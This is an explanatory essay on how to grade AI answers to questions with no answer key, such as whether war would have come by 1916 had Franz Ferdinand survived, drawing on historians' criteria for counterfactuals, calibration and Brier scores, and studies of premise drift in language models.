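# Grading AI answers to questions with no checkable answer, using historians' standards for counterfactuals

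## What can be graded when an answer cannot be checked

Evaluators usually grade an AI system by comparing its answers with ground truth, meaning an independently known correct answer to each question. Arithmetic problems and questions about capital cities have such answers, but other questions do not. One example is whether a general European war would have begun by the end of 1916 if Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, had survived 28 June 1914. Gavrilo Princip shot him dead in Sarajevo that day, and the First World War began about a month later. An AI model will answer the question, perhaps with "probably yes, 65 per cent" and a page of reasons, but nobody can check whether the answer is right.

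Evaluators need another standard for answers that cannot be checked. Historians and political scientists have argued about counterfactual claims for more than a century, and their debate has produced written tests for telling good claims from bad ones. An evaluator can turn those tests into a rubric, a written list of criteria that describes each score level.

### Three kinds of question without an answer key

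The Franz Ferdinand question asks for a counterfactual, which is a claim about what would have happened if something that did happen had not, or the reverse. Its "if" part, the archduke's survival, is the antecedent, and its "then" part, a general war by the end of 1916, is the consequent. The question has no answer key because history ran only once. In a drug trial, the patients who get no drug show what would have happened without it, but there is no second 1914 to use for comparison. For this reason, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, subtitled a class on counterfactual history "The Elusive Control Groups in Policy Debates". Archives hold a good deal about what Vienna and Berlin wanted in June 1914, which bears on the answer, but they have no record of what would have happened that July if the archduke had lived.

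Questions about the far future are different, because an answer will eventually exist. In the year 2500, it will be a fact whether more people live off the Earth than on it, but that is nearly five centuries too late for anyone deciding now whether to trust the model. For next month's election, graders can wait for the result. A good record on elections is some evidence about a forecaster, though nobody knows how much of that skill remains when forecasting centuries ahead instead of months.

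Waiting does not help with philosophical questions. No event would settle, for example, whether a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a small population of very happy people. An evaluator could write an answer key by polling philosophers or adopting a favourite theory, but the marks would then measure agreement with the poll or the theory.

History is a useful model for all of these questions because it has the same difficulty in a mild form. Historians often have rich evidence but no answer key, and they still have to prefer some answers to others. *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020), a post on the University of Turku blog Futures of Science, points out that people use the same generalisations to support claims about an unrealised past and to estimate what will happen in the future. Philosophy fits the model least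 well, since many philosophical answers contain no altered event and no chain of causes to follow.

### Why historians cannot avoid judging counterfactuals

The sociologist Max Weber made the basic case for asking counterfactual questions in 1905. The historian Eduard Meyer had thought it idle to ask what would have happened if Bismarck had not decided on war in 1866. Weber replied that answering the question settles how much causal weight the decision deserves among countless other factors, and that a historian who calls the decision important has already answered it.

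The political scientist James Fearon argues in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991) that a scholar who claims C caused E, but cannot run an experiment, can support the claim in only two ways. The scholar can collect other real cases, some with C and some without, and see whether E goes along with C, or imagine the original case without C and argue about whether E would still have happened.

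Fearon counts statistical degrees of freedom as the number of cases, minus the number of explanatory variables, minus one. One war and one proposed cause give 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Negative degrees of freedom can't support a causal claim, so the scholar must add cases, real or imagined. Anyone who explains a single event without bringing in other real ones has therefore relied on an imagined one, even if they don't say so.

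Sometimes there are no suitable real cases to compare. Nuclear weapons are a popular explanation for why the major powers have not fought each other since 1945, but no earlier period had them, so comparison with earlier periods cannot isolate their effect. The political scientist John Mueller, who thinks the peace would have held anyway, had to argue about a post-war world without the bomb. Large samples do not entirely remove the need for counterfactuals. Fearon shows that a causal reading of a regression on non-experimental data assumes that the unmeasured causes would not have shifted systematically if the measured ones had taken different values.

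Fearon argues that an imagined case, which nobody can observe, is credible when it is supported by knowledge of the historical facts and by general principles that have some support independent of the hypothesis being tested. His main example comes from another political scientist, Stephen Van Evera, who blamed the First World War partly on a "cult of the offensive", the belief among European leaders that striking first brought enormous advantages. To defend this claim, Van Evera imagined that the leaders of 1914 knew how strong defence really was, and worked out what sensible people with that knowledge would have done. He reasoned that they would have felt less pressure to mobilise first and had more time to reverse mistakes. The step from belief to behaviour relies on a principle of rationality. A generalisation or fact that links antecedent to consequent in this way is called a connecting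 principle, and much of grading consists of finding and testing these principles.

Fearon's argument shows that scholars must judge counterfactuals, but he gives no firm answer on whether they can judge them well. He denies that any special method could determine precisely what would have happened, and claims only that some arguments are more credible than others. That is a modest but workable start for an evaluator, who needs a defensible ranking of answers but doesn't need to know the truth about 1916.

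### The case against "what if"

Many historians reject counterfactuals. *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (Lebow 2000) names E. H. Carr and E. P. Thompson among the opponents. In 1978 Thompson dismissed counterfactuals with a mock-German insult that he glossed as "unhistorical shit", and a writer for History News Network recalls absorbing that attitude in graduate school. The most sustained attack came from the Cambridge historian Richard Evans in *Altered Pasts* (2014). A newspaper article by Evans on the same subject ran under a headline calling "what if" a waste of time, but *Really?* (The Counterfactual History Review, 2014) suggests that an editor may have written the headline, since Evans had just spent years writing a book about counterfactuals.

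Rosenfeld (2014), in *Whither 'What If' History?*, reduces Evans's complaints to plausibility, politicization and popularity. Popularity is not a flaw in an argument, but the other two complaints deserve an answer, and so does the objection about evidence that underlies them. Historians follow rules for handling evidence, and Evans sees little or nothing in an imagined past to which those rules could apply.

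The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *What If Counterfactuals Never Existed?*, a review of the book, replies that historians explain as well as narrate, and that nobody can call something a cause unless they have a view of what would have happened without it. Evans rejects the suggestion that Germany would have pursued milder aims had Britain stayed neutral in 1914, but his claim that German aims would have been much the same is also a counterfactual. Lebow notes that Carr's account of Stalin hijacking the Bolshevik Revolution also implies a counterfactual, that socialism would have developed differently without Stalin.

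Evans's defence is that historians seldom call a cause necessary. They say "probably", and they give so many causes that the event is overdetermined, meaning it would have happened even if one of them had not operated. But calling an event overdetermined is itself a bold counterfactual claim. For the First World War, it is more or less the claim that Europe would have gone to war without the murder in Sarajevo. Adding "probably" attaches a rough probability to the counterfactual but does not remove it.

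Lebow thinks the evidence for factual and counterfactual history differs only in degree. He and Janice Gross Stein searched archives in four countries for a book on Cold War crises and found no hard evidence of the motives behind some of Kennedy's and Khrushchev's key decisions, so even the factual account of those decisions is largely inference. Some counterfactuals, by contrast, have plenty of evidence. After the arrest of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union, the agency asked a team of experts which procedures might have exposed him sooner, and the team could draw on detailed knowledge of his habits and his handlers' methods. The historian Jay Winter used life-insurance data to estimate how many British men of each age would have died in 1914–18 without a war, then compared those figures with the actual deaths.

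Counterfactual history seems to me clearly legitimate, because a historian who offers causes is already making claims about what would have happened without them. Evans's criticisms of its quality are often right, and Sunstein concedes a good deal. Sunstein would reject counterfactuals that get the historical context wrong, depend on wildly elaborate causal chains, or start from a change so large that nothing after it is predictable. A grader can look for all of these faults.

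### Six criteria

For a long time scholars had no agreed list of such faults. Tetlock and Belkin (2020), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, a book that first appeared in 1996, offered one. Futures of Science gives their six criteria in the original wording. In plainer terms:

1. Clarity: say exactly what changes and exactly what is supposed to follow.
2. Cotenability: use connecting principles that can hold together with each other and with the antecedent.
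3. Minimal rewrite: alter as few well-established historical facts as possible.
4. Consistency with theory: use connecting principles that agree with well-established theoretical generalisations.
5. Consistency with statistics: use connecting principles that agree with well-established statistical generalisations.
6. Projectability: draw out what the connecting principles imply for other real cases, and check.

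Lebow objects that the social sciences have few if any generally accepted theories to use in applying the list's fourth criterion. Tetlock and Belkin themselves worried that each school of thought could supply its own favourite counterfactuals. The Turku post disputes parts of the list but still concludes that it captures the core of sound counterfactual reasoning.

An argument can meet all six criteria and still reach a false conclusion. Two careful answers about 1916 might both deserve high marks, even if one gives a probability of 65 per cent and the other 20.

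### What remains to be graded

An AI might give this short answer to the opening question: "Germany's chancellor believed that a continental war was coming and that Germany's chances of winning it shrank every year. Germany would therefore have found another occasion to fight. The probability of a general war by the end of 1916 is 65 per cent." A grader can examine four things in this answer without knowing what would have happened. The division into four is practical and does not come from Tetlock and Belkin.

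A grader first checks the facts, in this case whether the chancellor, Bethmann-Hollweg, believed what the answer attributes to him. According to Lebow he did, and German historians broadly agree that he did not set out to provoke a European war. The answer's factual claim passes, and the grader now has a reason to examine the inference the answer draws with the word "therefore".

That word links one step to the next, and a grader can assess such links too. Pessimism about a later war leads to an earlier one only if some connecting principle holds, for instance that leaders who expect their position to worsen tend to start the war while they can. The answer never states this principle. A grader can mark the omission and also ask whether the principle holds in other cases.

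A grader can also check whether the stated probability of 65 per cent fits the reasons given, and whether the rest of the answer treats the war as likely or as certain. A number also lets graders compare the answer with others, which a phrase like "quite possibly" does not.

Finally, a grader can check whether a model's probabilities for related questions are coherent, meaning that together they follow the rules of probability. Suppose the same model gives a 70 per cent probability of a general war by the end of 1915 but a lower probability of one by the end of 1916. Any war that begins by the end of 1915 has also begun by the end of 1916, so the earlier date cannot be more probable. At least one of the two numbers is wrong, and a grader can know this without knowing any history.

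The first two of these make up truthfulness, which is deliberately defined narrowly here. An answer is truthful if its checkable claims are true and it asserts no more than its stated grounds support. The sample answer would have failed the second condition if it had concluded from the chancellor's gloom that war was certain by 1916, even though all its facts were correct.

### Calibration and the Brier score

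Probabilities have a standard of their own. Calibration is the match, over many questions, between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70 per cent, about 70 in 100 occur. The usual score for probability forecasts, the Brier score, takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares it, and averages the result over all the questions. Lower is better. With three invented forecasts:

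| Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.49, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.16. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one who said 0.5 every time would score 0.25. The score measures more than calibration. If half the events happen, the forecaster who always says 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but still scores 0.25, because those forecasts don't help anyone tell which events will happen.

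A single answer cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated, even when the outcome is known. If one forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.7, another gives it 0.9, and it happens, their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.01, so the second looks better. But if both give those same probabilities on 100 similar questions and 70 turn out yes, the first averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and the second averages 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. The first forecaster was calibrated, since 70% of the events happened, even though the single result favored the second.

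No one can observe what would have happened if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived. Asking a thousand counterfactuals does not help, because none of them has an observable outcome. An evaluator can measure a model's calibration on questions that do resolve and assume that it carries over to counterfactuals, or can grade something other than accuracy, such as whether the model's probabilities are consistent with one another or how close they are to other forecasters' predictions.

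## Fixing the question and judging the change it starts from

Two AI models can give different probabilities of a general war by the end of 1916 just because they make different assumptions about how the archduke survived. A grader who compared the two numbers would mistake an unclear question for a disagreement about history. Grading therefore starts with clarifying the question, before anyone reads an answer.

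### Writing the question out in full

A gradable counterfactual question states its antecedent, its consequent, the date on which the imagined history diverges from the real one, and a horizon, the last date on which the consequent still counts. "If Franz Ferdinand had survived" doesn't specify how he survived. The political scientist Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, lists four ways it could have happened. Princip might have fired and missed, or missed the archduke but killed his wife Sophie. He might never have fired after an earlier bomb attack failed that day, or there might have been no attempt at all. Levy points out that Austria-Hungary's response, and so the likelihood of war, depends on which of these the question means. Sophie's murder would still have given Vienna a grievance against Serbia, but an uneventful visit would not.

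The consequent needs to be just as specific. "War" could mean a local war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia or a world war, and the question could cover only that summer or the next several years. A fuller version might read: "Suppose that on 28 June 1914 both of Princip's shots had missed and the police had arrested him on the spot. Would a war that included Germany, Russia and France have begun by 31 December 1916?"

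Levy recommends a moderate amount of detail in both the antecedent and the consequent. Every detail in the consequent lowers its probability, so a war that begins in spring 1916 with a German attack through Belgium is less likely than a war. The question stipulates the details in the antecedent, so they don't make the consequent less likely, but each one makes the starting point harder to believe. A practical test is to add a detail only if an informed person would change their probability on learning it, as they would for Sophie's death but not for the colour of the car.

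### Saying how the change comes about

Veli Virmajoki, who wrote the Futures of Science post on the six criteria, uses his own breakfast to show why it matters how the antecedent comes about. He ate oatmeal, and he asks whether he would have eaten bread if there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen. He would have if his children had finished the oatmeal, but if he had not gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either.

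Virmajoki does not think this defeats counterfactual reasoning. To find out how a change in the oatmeal affects breakfast, Virmajoki says, we should change it in a way that has no separate effect on breakfast, by simply removing it. We should also hold fixed anything that would change only because the removal was strange. This is Virmajoki's reply to the possible objection that oatmeal vanishing overnight would frighten its owner, who might end up in hospital instead of eating bread.

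The question also has to specify which consequences of the change are allowed to follow. Virmajoki's example is Finland without the Winter War, the Soviet invasion of 1939. One can ask what would have happened if Finland had still allied itself with Germany, or let the alliance depend on what came before. Both questions are reasonable, and a model that answers one should not lose marks for failing to answer the other.

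### What if it were made to happen, and what if it happened?

The breakfast example also shows two readings that everyday English doesn't distinguish. On the causal reading, someone intervenes to remove the oatmeal from the kitchen. On the conditional reading, someone learns that the oatmeal is missing and asks what is likely given that news, including why it is missing. Virmajoki argues that people confuse "had X been different" with "in the most likely circumstances where X was different". He adds that the second formula leads to a regress, since those circumstances would have had their own most likely circumstances, and so on.

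Ezra Karger and colleagues give a policy example in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), a paper on grading forecasters by one another's predictions. Suppose a government wants to know whether a mask mandate would reduce deaths, and asks forecasters how many people will die with a mandate and how many without one. A government may impose a mandate because an outbreak is severe, so an honest forecaster who believes that mandates save lives could still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one.

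Invented figures for 100 places of equal population show the size of the problem:

| Outbreak | Places | Places that adopt a mandate | Deaths per 100,000 with a mandate | Deaths per 100,000 without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Mild | 60 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

In both rows the mandate cuts deaths by a fifth. But on the conditional reading, the right answers are an average of (30 × 40 + 10 × 8) / 40 = 32 deaths per 100,000 for the 40 places with mandates and (10 × 50 + 50 × 10) / 60, or about 17, for the 60 without. The causal reading compares imposing the mandate everywhere, which gives (40 × 40 + 60 × 8) / 100 = 20.8, with imposing it nowhere, which gives (40 × 50 + 60 × 10) / 100 = 26. Mandates therefore look harmful on the conditional reading even though they reduce deaths. A grader who has not settled which reading applies could mark either pair of answers wrong.

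The same gap appears in the 1914 case. If there had been no attempt on the archduke's life, the most likely reason might be calmer relations between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which would themselves have made war less likely. If Princip had fired and missed, we could infer little about anything else. Levy cites a study by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken that relies on this difference. They treated the success or failure of an assassination attempt as close to chance, which they could not do for the attempts themselves, and found that successful assassinations affected the likelihood of war and of institutional change. The two readings nearly coincide when the antecedent depends on something close to chance, so question-writers should prefer such antecedents where they can.

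Questions about the future need the same decision. "If there is a world government in 2300, will wars be rare?" could be about what such a government would do, or about what its existence would imply about the world, since perhaps only an already peaceful world would create one.

### Splitting the answer into parts

With the question fixed, the grader takes the answer apart. The sample answer from the previous section comes apart like this:

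| Part | In the sample answer |
|---|---|
| Antecedent | The archduke survives; no word on how |
| Factual claims | The chancellor expected a continental war and thought Germany's chances were shrinking |
| Connecting principle | Unstated; perhaps that leaders who expect their position to worsen start wars while they can |
| Consequent | Germany finds another occasion, and a general war begins by the end of 1916 |
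| Probability | 65 per cent, for the whole chain |

The split shows that the argument here depends mostly on the claim that another occasion would have turned up. The US national security adviser McGeorge Bundy took that view of the 1965 attack on the American base at Pleiku, often named as a cause of escalation in Vietnam. Levy quotes his remark that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would have come along soon. Historians disagree about whether the same was true of the assassination at Sarajevo. In Levy's account, Lebow holds that the war would almost certainly not have occurred without the assassination, while Paul Schroeder thinks that avoiding the war would have taken too many changes, each too hard to bring about. An answer that assumes, without argument, that another occasion would have turned up fails to address the main dispute.

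### The minimal-rewrite rule

The grader can now judge the antecedent. Under Tetlock and Belkin's third criterion, the minimal-rewrite rule, it should alter as few well-established historical facts as possible. The rule is meant to exclude antecedents like "Napoleon had missiles". That looks like a single change, but a France able to build missiles would have needed the chemistry, metalworking and industry of a much later century, and its enemies would presumably have had some of these too. With so much changed, almost nothing known about the real Europe of 1815 would help anyone say who would have won at Waterloo.

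That is the main purpose of the rule, which Lebow traces to Max Weber. Weber reasoned that the more a counterfactual changes people's values, goals and circumstances, the harder their behaviour is to predict. Levy compares the rule to a controlled comparison, where the researcher looks for two cases that are alike in every respect but one. An imagined case never matches the real one perfectly, because one change in a society sets off others.

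Levy adds the corollary that a rewrite of history is better the more probable the imagined event was beforehand and the less probable the real one was. The archduke's survival is nearly ideal by this standard. Princip had already given up hope when a wrong turn brought the car to a stop in front of him, and Levy judges that the assassination had been more likely to fail all along. A victory for Al Gore in the 2000 US presidential election also does well, since it needed only a few more valid ballots in Florida. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 does badly, because whatever could have produced it would have changed so much else that nobody could trace the absence of a Cold War to democracy.

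A change to a decision is harder to judge than a change to a bullet's path. The historian Niall Ferguson would admit only alternatives that people at the time considered and wrote down. Lebow and Levy both find this too strict, and Lebow notes that it would rule out accidents, including the archduke's driver keeping to the planned route. Levy asks instead why the leaders neglected an option. Restoring it is a small change if a message went astray, but a large one if they thought they could not afford it or would suffer for it at home. Ferguson's own claim that a bigger German army might have averted the First World War fails this test, because he calls the plan for 300,000 more men "politically impossible" in 1913.

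"As few facts as possible" suggests counting, but the rule gives no unit to count in. One workable procedure, which none of these writers proposes, has four steps:

1. Write down the change itself.
2. Add every other fact, at that time or earlier, that would have to change to make it possible.
3. Leave out whatever follows from the change, because that belongs to the consequent.
4. Estimate how likely all the listed changes were, taken together, shortly before the date on which the histories part.

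A missed shot requires only one change, while the list of changes needed to give Napoleon missiles has no obvious end. The fourth step is there because, as Lebow says, the nature of the changes matters more than their number. Suppose one history requires three independent changes, each with a probability of 0.5, and another requires a single change with a probability of 0.01. The three together have a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, more than twelve times that of the single change. A grader should record both the count and the probability. A longer list still takes more work to assess, because each altered fact has its own effects to trace.

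### Lewis's small miracles

Philosophers have their own version of the problem. In David Lewis's theory, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true, roughly, when C happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours among those where A happens. The theory needs an account of similarity. The philosopher Kit Fine pointed out that "if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true, yet a world where the button fails to work stays much more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979) with a ranking of what matters, most important first:

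1. Avoid big, widespread breaches of the laws of nature.
2. Maximise the stretch of space and time in which the facts match ours exactly.
3. Avoid even small, local breaches of those laws.
4. Give little or no weight to facts that match ours only approximately.

On this ranking, the closest world matches ours exactly until just before Nixon decides. Then a small miracle occurs, perhaps a few extra neurons firing in his brain, and he presses the button. After that, events follow the ordinary laws and the missiles fly. A second small miracle could stop the signal, but it would not restore an exact match with our world, because pressing the button leaves traces such as a fingerprint and a memory. Removing all the traces would take a big miracle, and leaving them gives only an approximate match, which counts for little in the ranking.

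For Sarajevo, the highest-ranked history matches the actual one until the instant before the shot, when Princip's hand jerks. A historian can suppose this without any breach of natural law, since pistol shots miss often enough. Lewis allowed a breach because, if the laws are deterministic, the same past could only have led to the same shot. For Napoleon, either an enormous miracle fills his arsenal overnight or the imagined history diverges from the actual one generations before he was born.

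Lewis's ranking and the minimal-rewrite rule both limit changes to the past but allow the future to look unfamiliar. Levy explicitly applies the rule to the antecedent and not to the consequent. An answer should therefore not lose marks merely because its Europe of 1916 looks strange. Keeping the past fixed also gives the causal reading, because it rules out reasoning backwards from the archduke's survival to better security in Sarajevo.

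### Plausible worlds, miracle worlds and Lebow's eight criteria

Lebow uses "miracle" in a looser sense. His plausible-world counterfactuals start from changes that fit what readers know was technologically, culturally and otherwise possible at the time, and must have a real chance of leading to the stated outcome. His miracle counterfactuals deliberately break those limits. One example, which he takes from Tetlock and Belkin, is that NATO would not have allowed the slaughter of Bosnians if they had been blue-nosed dolphins. It is meant to suggest that NATO was slow to act because many of the victims were Muslims. John Mueller's peaceful Cold War without nuclear weapons is also a miracle counterfactual in Lebow's sense, since removing the bomb would require changing a century of science and politics.

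For plausible worlds, Lebow proposes eight criteria:

1. Clarity. Define the antecedent, the consequent and the principles that link them, along with the conditions the antecedent needs. Quarantines might have slowed the Black Death, but fourteenth-century towns had neither the necessary idea of disease nor the authority to impose them.
2. Cotenability. The antecedent must not undercut the principles that link it to the consequent.
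3. Safe enabling changes. Whatever else must change to make the antecedent possible must not undermine the argument. A President Nixon in 1962 needs a different election in 1960, which might have altered American and Soviet policy.
4. Historical consistency. Follow the minimal-rewrite rule whenever possible.
5. Theoretical consistency. Name the theories, findings or assumptions behind each causal step.
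6. No conjunction fallacy. A chain is less probable than its links. If each step has a probability of 50 per cent given the steps before it, five steps leave about 3 per cent.
7. Interconnectedness. Ask what else the change would have altered. Nixon might well have bombed Soviet missiles in Cuba, but he would probably also have sent troops to the Bay of Pigs in 1961. If they had overthrown Castro, there would have been no missiles to bomb.
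8. Second-order counterfactuals. Ask whether later events would have pushed history back on course. Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker think Spain could have conquered England in 1588, but that England would have thrown off Spanish rule fairly soon.

Four of these adapt Tetlock and Belkin's list, the sixth comes from later work by Tetlock, and the third, seventh and eighth are Lebow's own. He drops projectability, the requirement that a counterfactual have implications scholars can test on other real cases, and has no separate criterion for statistical generalisations. Both omissions matter to a grader, because an argument can be clear, complete and consistent while resting on a principle that fails everywhere else. Lebow says his criteria weed out poor counterfactuals but cannot prove good ones.

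### Objections to the rule

Lebow keeps the minimal-rewrite rule but thinks many of the criteria other scholars have proposed are too restrictive, and he identifies a conflict within Tetlock and Belkin's list. Their theoretical criterion favours counterfactuals backed by good theories. But theories of international politics mostly concern large structures, such as the balance of power or whether states are democracies, which a small rewrite can't change. The best small rewrites are assassinations, illnesses and undelivered messages, which lie outside any theory of politics. A grader who applies both criteria to the starting event will therefore reject nearly everything. The conflict eases if theory has to support only what follows the change. In a counterfactual where Princip misses, the claim about what Germany did next would need support, but the miss itself wouldn't need a theory to explain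 it.

Schroeder objects that a major change alters too much to explain what really happened, and a minor change alters too little. Levy replies that small events sometimes have very large effects, and that learning a different leader would have made no difference is also informative. His reply works for a missed shot or a close election. It is less useful for asking whether the alliance system caused the war, since no small change of that kind would have removed the alliances.

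Virmajoki goes further and denies that the rule is universal. He argues that X explains Y whenever Y would have been different had X been different, however far-fetched the change in X. He still accepts the rule as practical advice, because a far-fetched change has no similar real cases to compare it with. He also accepts it for explanations that aim to show that an event was contingent, meaning that it could easily have gone otherwise, because only a small change can show that.

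In *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments, and Singular Causal Analysis in History* (2009), the philosopher Julian Reiss argues that historians who use this method find difference makers, which are not the same as causes. If a second gunman had stood ready to fire if Princip missed, Princip's shot would still have caused the archduke's death, but the archduke would have died without it. Even a perfect minimal rewrite would show only that the shot made no difference. When an answer moves from "it would have happened anyway" to "so this was not a cause", the grader should check whether it defends that step.

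### When to apply the rule

Virmajoki's objection is right about explanation, but it does not show that far-fetched counterfactuals are easy to assess. Whether to use the rule depends on who chose the antecedent and for what purpose.

| Task | Use of the rule |
|---|---|
| The model picks the change, as in "How might Europe have avoided war in 1914?" | Grade the antecedent by it |
| The model claims that an event was a near miss | Apply it strictly, since a large rewrite cannot support the claim |
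| The question fixes the change | Leave the antecedent ungraded; check that the answer adds no needless changes |
| The change serves a moral comparison or explores a theory | Do not apply it |
| The question concerns the future or a philosophical principle and alters no past fact | Do not apply it |

Test questions usually specify the change to history. If the evaluator asks what Napoleon would have done with missiles, the model should not lose marks for that premise, but it should lose marks if it also adds railways that the question doesn't require.

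A far-fetched antecedent should still affect the mark for confidence. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), on AI systems that simulate how an environment changes, similarly requires a valid counterfactual to keep the factual evidence and modify only the mechanism in question. If nobody can verify that it does so, the system should report uncertainty or bounds instead of one confident story. On the question of Napoleon's missiles, an answer that gives a range of 20 to 80 per cent may deserve a better mark than a fluent answer that gives 90 per cent.

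### Premise drift

A model's answer can accept the antecedent at first and later rely on facts that the antecedent rules out. This is premise drift. In the Sarajevo case, an answer might say that Archduke Franz Ferdinand survives and then that Vienna sends Serbia an ultimatum over his murder. A subtler error would be to say that Karl becomes emperor in November 1916, since Karl succeeded Franz Joseph only because Franz Ferdinand, the heir, was dead.

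Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) illustrate the difficulty in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* by asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. The model has to set aside one stored fact, that Paris is in France, and keep another, that the tower is in Paris.

In the researchers' main test, models read a premise about cause and effect, then answered whether one event causes another. Guessing would score 50 per cent. When the premise agreed with what the models already knew, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 (in its "Thinking" mode) scored between 90 and 100 per cent. When it added something new, such as that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, they scored between 60 and 75 per cent. When it contradicted what they knew, such as that heavy rain makes deserts expand, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. Asking GPT-4o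 to reason step by step did not prevent the fall, and further training on 160 counterfactual examples helped only slightly. The wording may explain part of the drop, because the prompt told the models to assume the new causal link but not to discard the old ones, so some "wrong" answers may have combined the two.

*Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) used logic problems, which leave less room for that doubt. "All cats are dogs" implies that some cats are dogs, whatever anyone knows about cats. The team tested 11 models from 2024 and early 2025 on six datasets, including a new set of 1,800 problems balanced between valid and invalid arguments and between believable and unbelievable conclusions. On valid arguments, the models averaged 72 per cent accuracy when the conclusion matched their knowledge and 58 per cent when it conflicted, although they were told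 to ignore whether the premises were true.

The average combines two kinds of model with very different gaps. Two of the 11, o3-mini and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering. Their gaps were only 0 to 4 points on the new dataset and on a set of syllogisms, whereas Qwen 2.5 72B, an ordinary model, fell from about 97 per cent to 49 on the syllogisms. The reasoning models had much larger gaps on some other datasets, but there the researchers had no independent labels for which conclusions conflicted with knowledge, so they relied on the models' own judgements. The best-controlled comparisons therefore suggest that reasoning models had largely overcome the problem in short logical puzzles.

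However, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *The Illusion of What If* that six frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, persistently drift from the premise in long answers to open questions.

*Better Think Thrice* (2026) suggests that models struggle with counterfactual questions because they have seen mainly the factual versions. Yamin and colleagues suspect that training for factual accuracy also discourages models from departing from stored facts. They trained small models from scratch without that factuality training, then trained them on counterfactual questions. These models made the opposite mistake of using the new premise even where it was irrelevant, as if moving New York to Canada would also move the Eiffel Tower. When the team instead mixed counterfactual examples into the original training, accuracy approached 100 per cent.

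A grader should watch for both errors, and can do so by writing two lists before reading any answers. For Sarajevo, the first list includes what the antecedent removes, which is the murder, the ultimatum that followed from it, and Karl's place as heir. The second includes what it leaves unchanged, such as the alliances, the Russian army's expansion and Franz Joseph's age. An answer drifts if it relies on anything from the first list, and it overcorrects if it discards something from the second without a reason. The grader needs to judge real events after 28 June 1914 case by case. Franz Joseph, who was 83 that summer, might well have died in 1916 anyway, so an answer that has him die then and cites his age has not drifted.

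The experiments by Joishy and colleagues also suggest when to make the lists. The researchers first asked the model, in a separate prompt, whether the conclusion was true in the real world, and only then asked it to work through the logic. This halved the accuracy gap, from 14 points to 7. Putting both requests in a single prompt did not help. The experiments tested models that answer questions, not models that grade answers, but an evaluator using a model judge could try the same order by having the judge list the excluded facts before giving it the answer.

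## Checking that the assumptions fit together

An answer with no premise drift can still contradict itself. It may use only facts that would still hold given the antecedent, but combine them with generalisations that cannot all be true, or that would undo the change the question asked for. Tetlock and Belkin's second criterion, cotenability, covers both faults. The term comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who used it in "The Problem of Counterfactual Conditionals" (1947) to address a puzzle about a match.

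### Goodman's match

Goodman's match was dry and well made, but nobody struck it and it never lit. "Had it been struck, it would have lit" seems plainly true. Striking alone does not light a match, though, because the match also has to be dry and have oxygen around it. Anyone who accepts the sentence is therefore combining the antecedent with some facts about the real match and a rough law, that dry, well-made matches light when someone strikes them in oxygen. The trouble is that a different choice of true facts, with the same law, gives an absurd result:

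| | Usual argument | Rival argument |
|---|---|---|
| Antecedent | Someone strikes the match | Someone strikes the match |
| Facts kept | Well made, oxygen present, dry | Well made, oxygen present, did not light |
| Conclusion | The match lights | The match was not dry |

Both arguments are logically valid. Oswaldo Chateaubriand (2011), restating the problem, explains that the rival argument uses an equivalent form of the same law: if someone strikes a well-made match in oxygen and it does not light, the match is not dry.

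Goodman concluded that consistency with the antecedent was too weak a test for which facts to keep. He therefore allowed only cotenable facts, meaning those that would not have been false if the antecedent had been true. "Someone struck the match" is consistent with "the match did not light", since damp matches often fail to light. But if someone had struck this match, it would have lit, so its failure to light is not cotenable with the antecedent.

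That rule is circular, and Goodman had no solution. The rule allows the assumption that the match was dry, because the match would still have been dry if someone had struck it. It rules out the assumption that the match didn't light, because the match would have lit if someone had struck it. Both reasons are counterfactuals, and the second is the claim that the argument was supposed to establish.

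The same mistake is easy to make about 1914. Someone might argue, "A general war began that August, so if Princip had missed, something else must have set it off." The war did begin that August, and it could have begun even if Princip had missed. But anyone who argues this way is assuming that it would have, which is the point in question.

### Ways out of the circle

David Lewis's similarity ranking is one way to solve this problem. In the world most similar to ours where someone strikes the match, the match is still dry, because making it damp would take a further change, and so it lights. Virmajoki, in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals* (2024), objects that Lewis's appeal to the laws of nature gives historians little help in working out what follows the change. No known law of nature predicts what Vienna would have done next if the shot had missed, so a grader still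 has to judge which principles of politics apply.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie suggested a test closer to everyday reasoning, in which the cotenable beliefs are the ones you would keep if you learned that the antecedent was true and adjusted your other beliefs to fit. *The Method of Thought Experiments* (2024) recounts Lewis's reply, which uses Lee Harvey Oswald's assassination of President Kennedy. "If Oswald did not kill Kennedy, someone else did" is acceptable, because a person who learned that Oswald was innocent would still believe that Kennedy was murdered. But most people reject a different claim, "If Oswald had not killed Kennedy, someone else would have."

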